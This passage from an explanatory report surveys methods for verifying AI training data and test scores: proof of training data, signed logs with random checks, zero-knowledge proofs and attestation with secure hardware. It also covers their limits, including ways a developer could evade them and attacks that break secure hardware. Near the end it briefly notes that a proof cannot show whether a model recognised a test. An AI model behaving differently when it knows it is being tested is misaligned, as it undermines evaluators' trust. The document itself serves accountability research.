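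*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, called proof of training data, in which the developer has to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced the model. To prevent the forgery, the developer must hash the dataset and use the result to generate both the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one document then gives a completely different order. A forger can't tailor examples to the weights, because it has to choose the examples before it knows what the weights will be.

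Choi and colleagues also found that just after a model sees examples, it briefly fits them better than others. The verifier can therefore check whether the loss on the examples listed for a training interval drops at the end of it. If the developer skipped those examples, the loss does not drop. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The verifier then re-runs intervals that look suspicious.

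The method has serious limits, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge:

- The verifier has to see the data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training.
- The test for skipped examples can't detect extra data that isn't in the log. Re-running can, but a modest addition in a few intervals would probably escape, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations.
- It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data along the way and nobody can fix the dataset in advance. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

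*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) leaves most of the checking to the developer. Its software adds a signed entry to a log for every update to the weights and links each entry to the one before. Each entry contains a hash of the update's data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. During training, the software also picks about 1% of the updates at random and repeats them on the developer's own machines. An outsider then only has to check the log, and can also ask whether a given sample was in the training data.

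If the software checks each update with a probability of 1%, the chance that *k* false updates all go unnoticed is

0.99^k

The chance of going undetected is less than 1% for a developer with 500 false updates, but 99% for a developer with only one. A developer that secretly mixed a large pirated library into its training would almost certainly be caught, but one that added a single novel to one update would almost certainly go undetected.

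The log also depends on a program that signs the entries on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't imitate or reverse-engineer it. That is a strong assumption about a company with expert programmers and full control of the machine. A cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled program, but they chose the program because it is faster.

People who work on AI treaties are also interested in partial re-running, since governments may trust each other even less than the public trusts companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium and puts it one to five years away. The paper suggests re-running the segments in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the verifier never takes the data off-site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists further checks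 that would make logs harder to fake, such as testing whether the saved models improve at the rate scaling laws predict.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier doesn't have to see the data or repeat the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for neural networks.

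The developer commits to the weights and data, rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations, and must then show that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a long sum. The developer can prove that such a sum is correct with a method called sumcheck. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the developer replies with a short formula that has to agree with its previous answer. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 2^30 terms takes 30 rounds.

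A developer that lies about the total has to keep its story consistent with random numbers it couldn't predict. If each formula is at most quadratic and the arithmetic uses numbers of about 256 bits, its chance of success is at most about

30 × 2 / 2^256

This is less than one in 10^75. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that every input-output pair appears in a fixed table of correct pairs.

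A cryptographic proof requires the verifier to trust only the mathematics, but producing it takes the developer a lot of computation and memory. AI chips are fast because they work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many of these proofs need numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and that the work fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

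Early systems proved the training of much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image recognition network. Researchers have since handled larger models by proving more limited kinds of training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves fine-tuning for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, or adapter. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at two to four minutes per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking a proof is much faster. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checks the proof for a full fine-tuning run in under a fifth of a second.

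This kind of proof would be of little use to the novelist. It can show which data the developer used to train the adapter, but it takes the original weights as given. If her book is in the training data, it is most likely in the far larger dataset used to train those weights.

Proving how a leading model was pre-trained would take far more computation. If the factor of a thousand also applied there, proving a three-month run would take 250 years on the same hardware. The developer could finish sooner with more machines, but the proof would still take about a thousand times as much computation as the training itself. The true factor could be different. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that proving only adapter updates makes the proof about ten times smaller than proving updates to all the weights. Some researchers are more optimistic. Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné,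 Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

A full proof of how a model was trained would let auditors check what was in its training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later choose a calculation and receive the result with a proof. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents contain a certain sentence from a novel, and a proven answer of zero would establish that the sentence was not in the dataset.

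*ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a method for fields such as healthcare that ties a model to a dataset an authority has approved. It takes less computation because it doesn't prove every training step. This may satisfy a hospital that wants to know whether a model's data was authorised. It is less useful to someone who suspects that the developer also used other data, because the proof can't show what happened in the steps it skips.

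### Secure hardware

Secure hardware takes much less computation than cryptographic proofs, but it requires trusting the companies that make the chips. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts with keys that the operator doesn't have. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software when it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed result, called an attestation, lets people elsewhere check which program is running.

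*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to link a model to its training data. The system combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 AI chip. A large dataset has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter it during training, so the system hashes each record as it reads it. The combined hash doesn't depend on reading order, because training usually draws examples at random. The attestation covers the code, settings, dataset and finished model together. If the code starts from random weights and reads only this dataset, no other data can have shaped the model. Somebody still has to read the code to confirm that it does this, since a hash doesn't reveal what a program does.

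Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. They measured this against a machine already in secure mode, so the figure excludes the overhead of secure mode itself. Some tasks slowed down much more. Calculating statistics for BookCorpus, a collection of books, took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the records were hashed one by one from disk.

| Method | What it can show | What the public has to trust | Added cost | Largest language model |
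|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | The log broadly matches the training | A verifier who sees the data, weights and code | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus re-runs | 1 billion parameters |
| Signed log with random checks (Liu and Sharma) | The developer made few undeclared updates, if any | A scrambled program on the developer's machines | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion |
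| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | Each fine-tuning step was correct for the committed data | Mathematical assumptions | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion, adapter only |
| Secure hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | A known program turned this dataset into this model | Intel and NVIDIA, and that nobody tampered with the chips | Under 11% for common operations, plus secure mode | 124 million for full training; 8 billion for fine-tuning |

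Leading developers train on many chips at once, which secure mode was not originally built for. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links. For older equipment, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes leaving the heavy computation to ordinary chips while a secure processor repeats a random sample of it.

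The larger worry is that attackers keep breaking secure hardware. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both exploit memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the key behind Intel's attestations. The paper also presents a software-only attack that obtains a root secret from one generation of AMD processors. Someone with such a key could sign an attestation for a training run that never took place.

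*TEE Anchor* points out that attackers can't easily reach machines in a well-guarded data centre. This is reassuring for a customer who worries about thieves, but much less so when the developer under suspicion also guards the building. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. A developer could make its attestations more credible by training in a data centre that an independent company runs, though the public would then have to trust that company too.

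### Proving a test score

The same tools can prove that a particular model got a particular score, which is much easier than proving how the developer trained it. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer loads its model into secure hardware and an auditor loads the test. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. The model's weights and the test questions can both stay private.

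Users can also verify that they are using the model that passed the test. This would help with a problem SecureBio found when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, whose variants responded differently to the same kind of dangerous request. An attested score applies only to the exact version tested, so changing a filter or training the model further would require a new test.

Liang and colleagues do something similar without secure hardware. They call their method a proof of training, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model. It works in this order:

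1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts medical texts.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score in zero knowledge.

The developer commits to the model before seeing the test, so it can't adjust the model to suit the questions. If the auditor writes new questions after the commitment, they can't have been in the training data, which avoids train-test overlap. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the parts of the computation that Liang and colleagues measured took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. They suggest that an auditor could also measure the model's loss on a particular text as a sign of memorisation. The proof would guarantee the loss figure, but interpreting it would still involve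 all the difficulties that affect statistical tests on a finished model.

Proofs of a model's answers are getting faster to produce. Xia and colleagues list a system called Attestable, whose vendor reports proving the output of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second on a single H100. At that speed, proving 1,000 exam answers of 500 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours. That is practical for an exam, though the leading models are probably much larger.

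A proven score can still be misleading. Secure hardware would still have signed OpenAI's wrong HealthBench scores, and a proof can't show whether a model recognised the test.

### Why a vague claim can't be proved

To use any of these methods, a developer first has to turn its claim into something a computer can check. A computer can't check OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on "diverse datasets", because nobody has defined how diverse a dataset must be. If OpenAI chose a definition, such as text in at least 50 languages with no single website supplying more than 1%, it could prove that its data met the definition. Readers would learn something from that specific claim even without a proof.

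The invented statement about the Sieve filter is precise enough to verify with secure hardware. The developer could commit to its dataset before and after filtering and run version 2.1 of Sieve inside that hardware. The attestation would show that this version turned the first dataset into the second and deleted 41 million items. Chantasantitam and colleagues have built such attestation for data processing. On a sample of BookCorpus, it added about one second to a four-minute job when the data fitted in memory, and more than two minutes when the system read the data from disk. A second attestation could show that the developer trained on the filtered data, which the audit log alone could not show.

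Before a developer can prove the claim "We did not train on your novel," it has to specify which stages of training the claim covers, whether it includes text from another model that was trained on the book, and what counts as a match. Cryptographic methods work best with exact matches. Shen and colleagues call this a key drawback and suggest that it may limit these methods mainly to information with only one possible form, such as metadata and the times of training runs. A developer could use a cryptographic commitment to prove that its dataset existed by a certain date, but to prove that no document in it retells the novel's plot, it would first need a test for retelling that the novelist also accepts.
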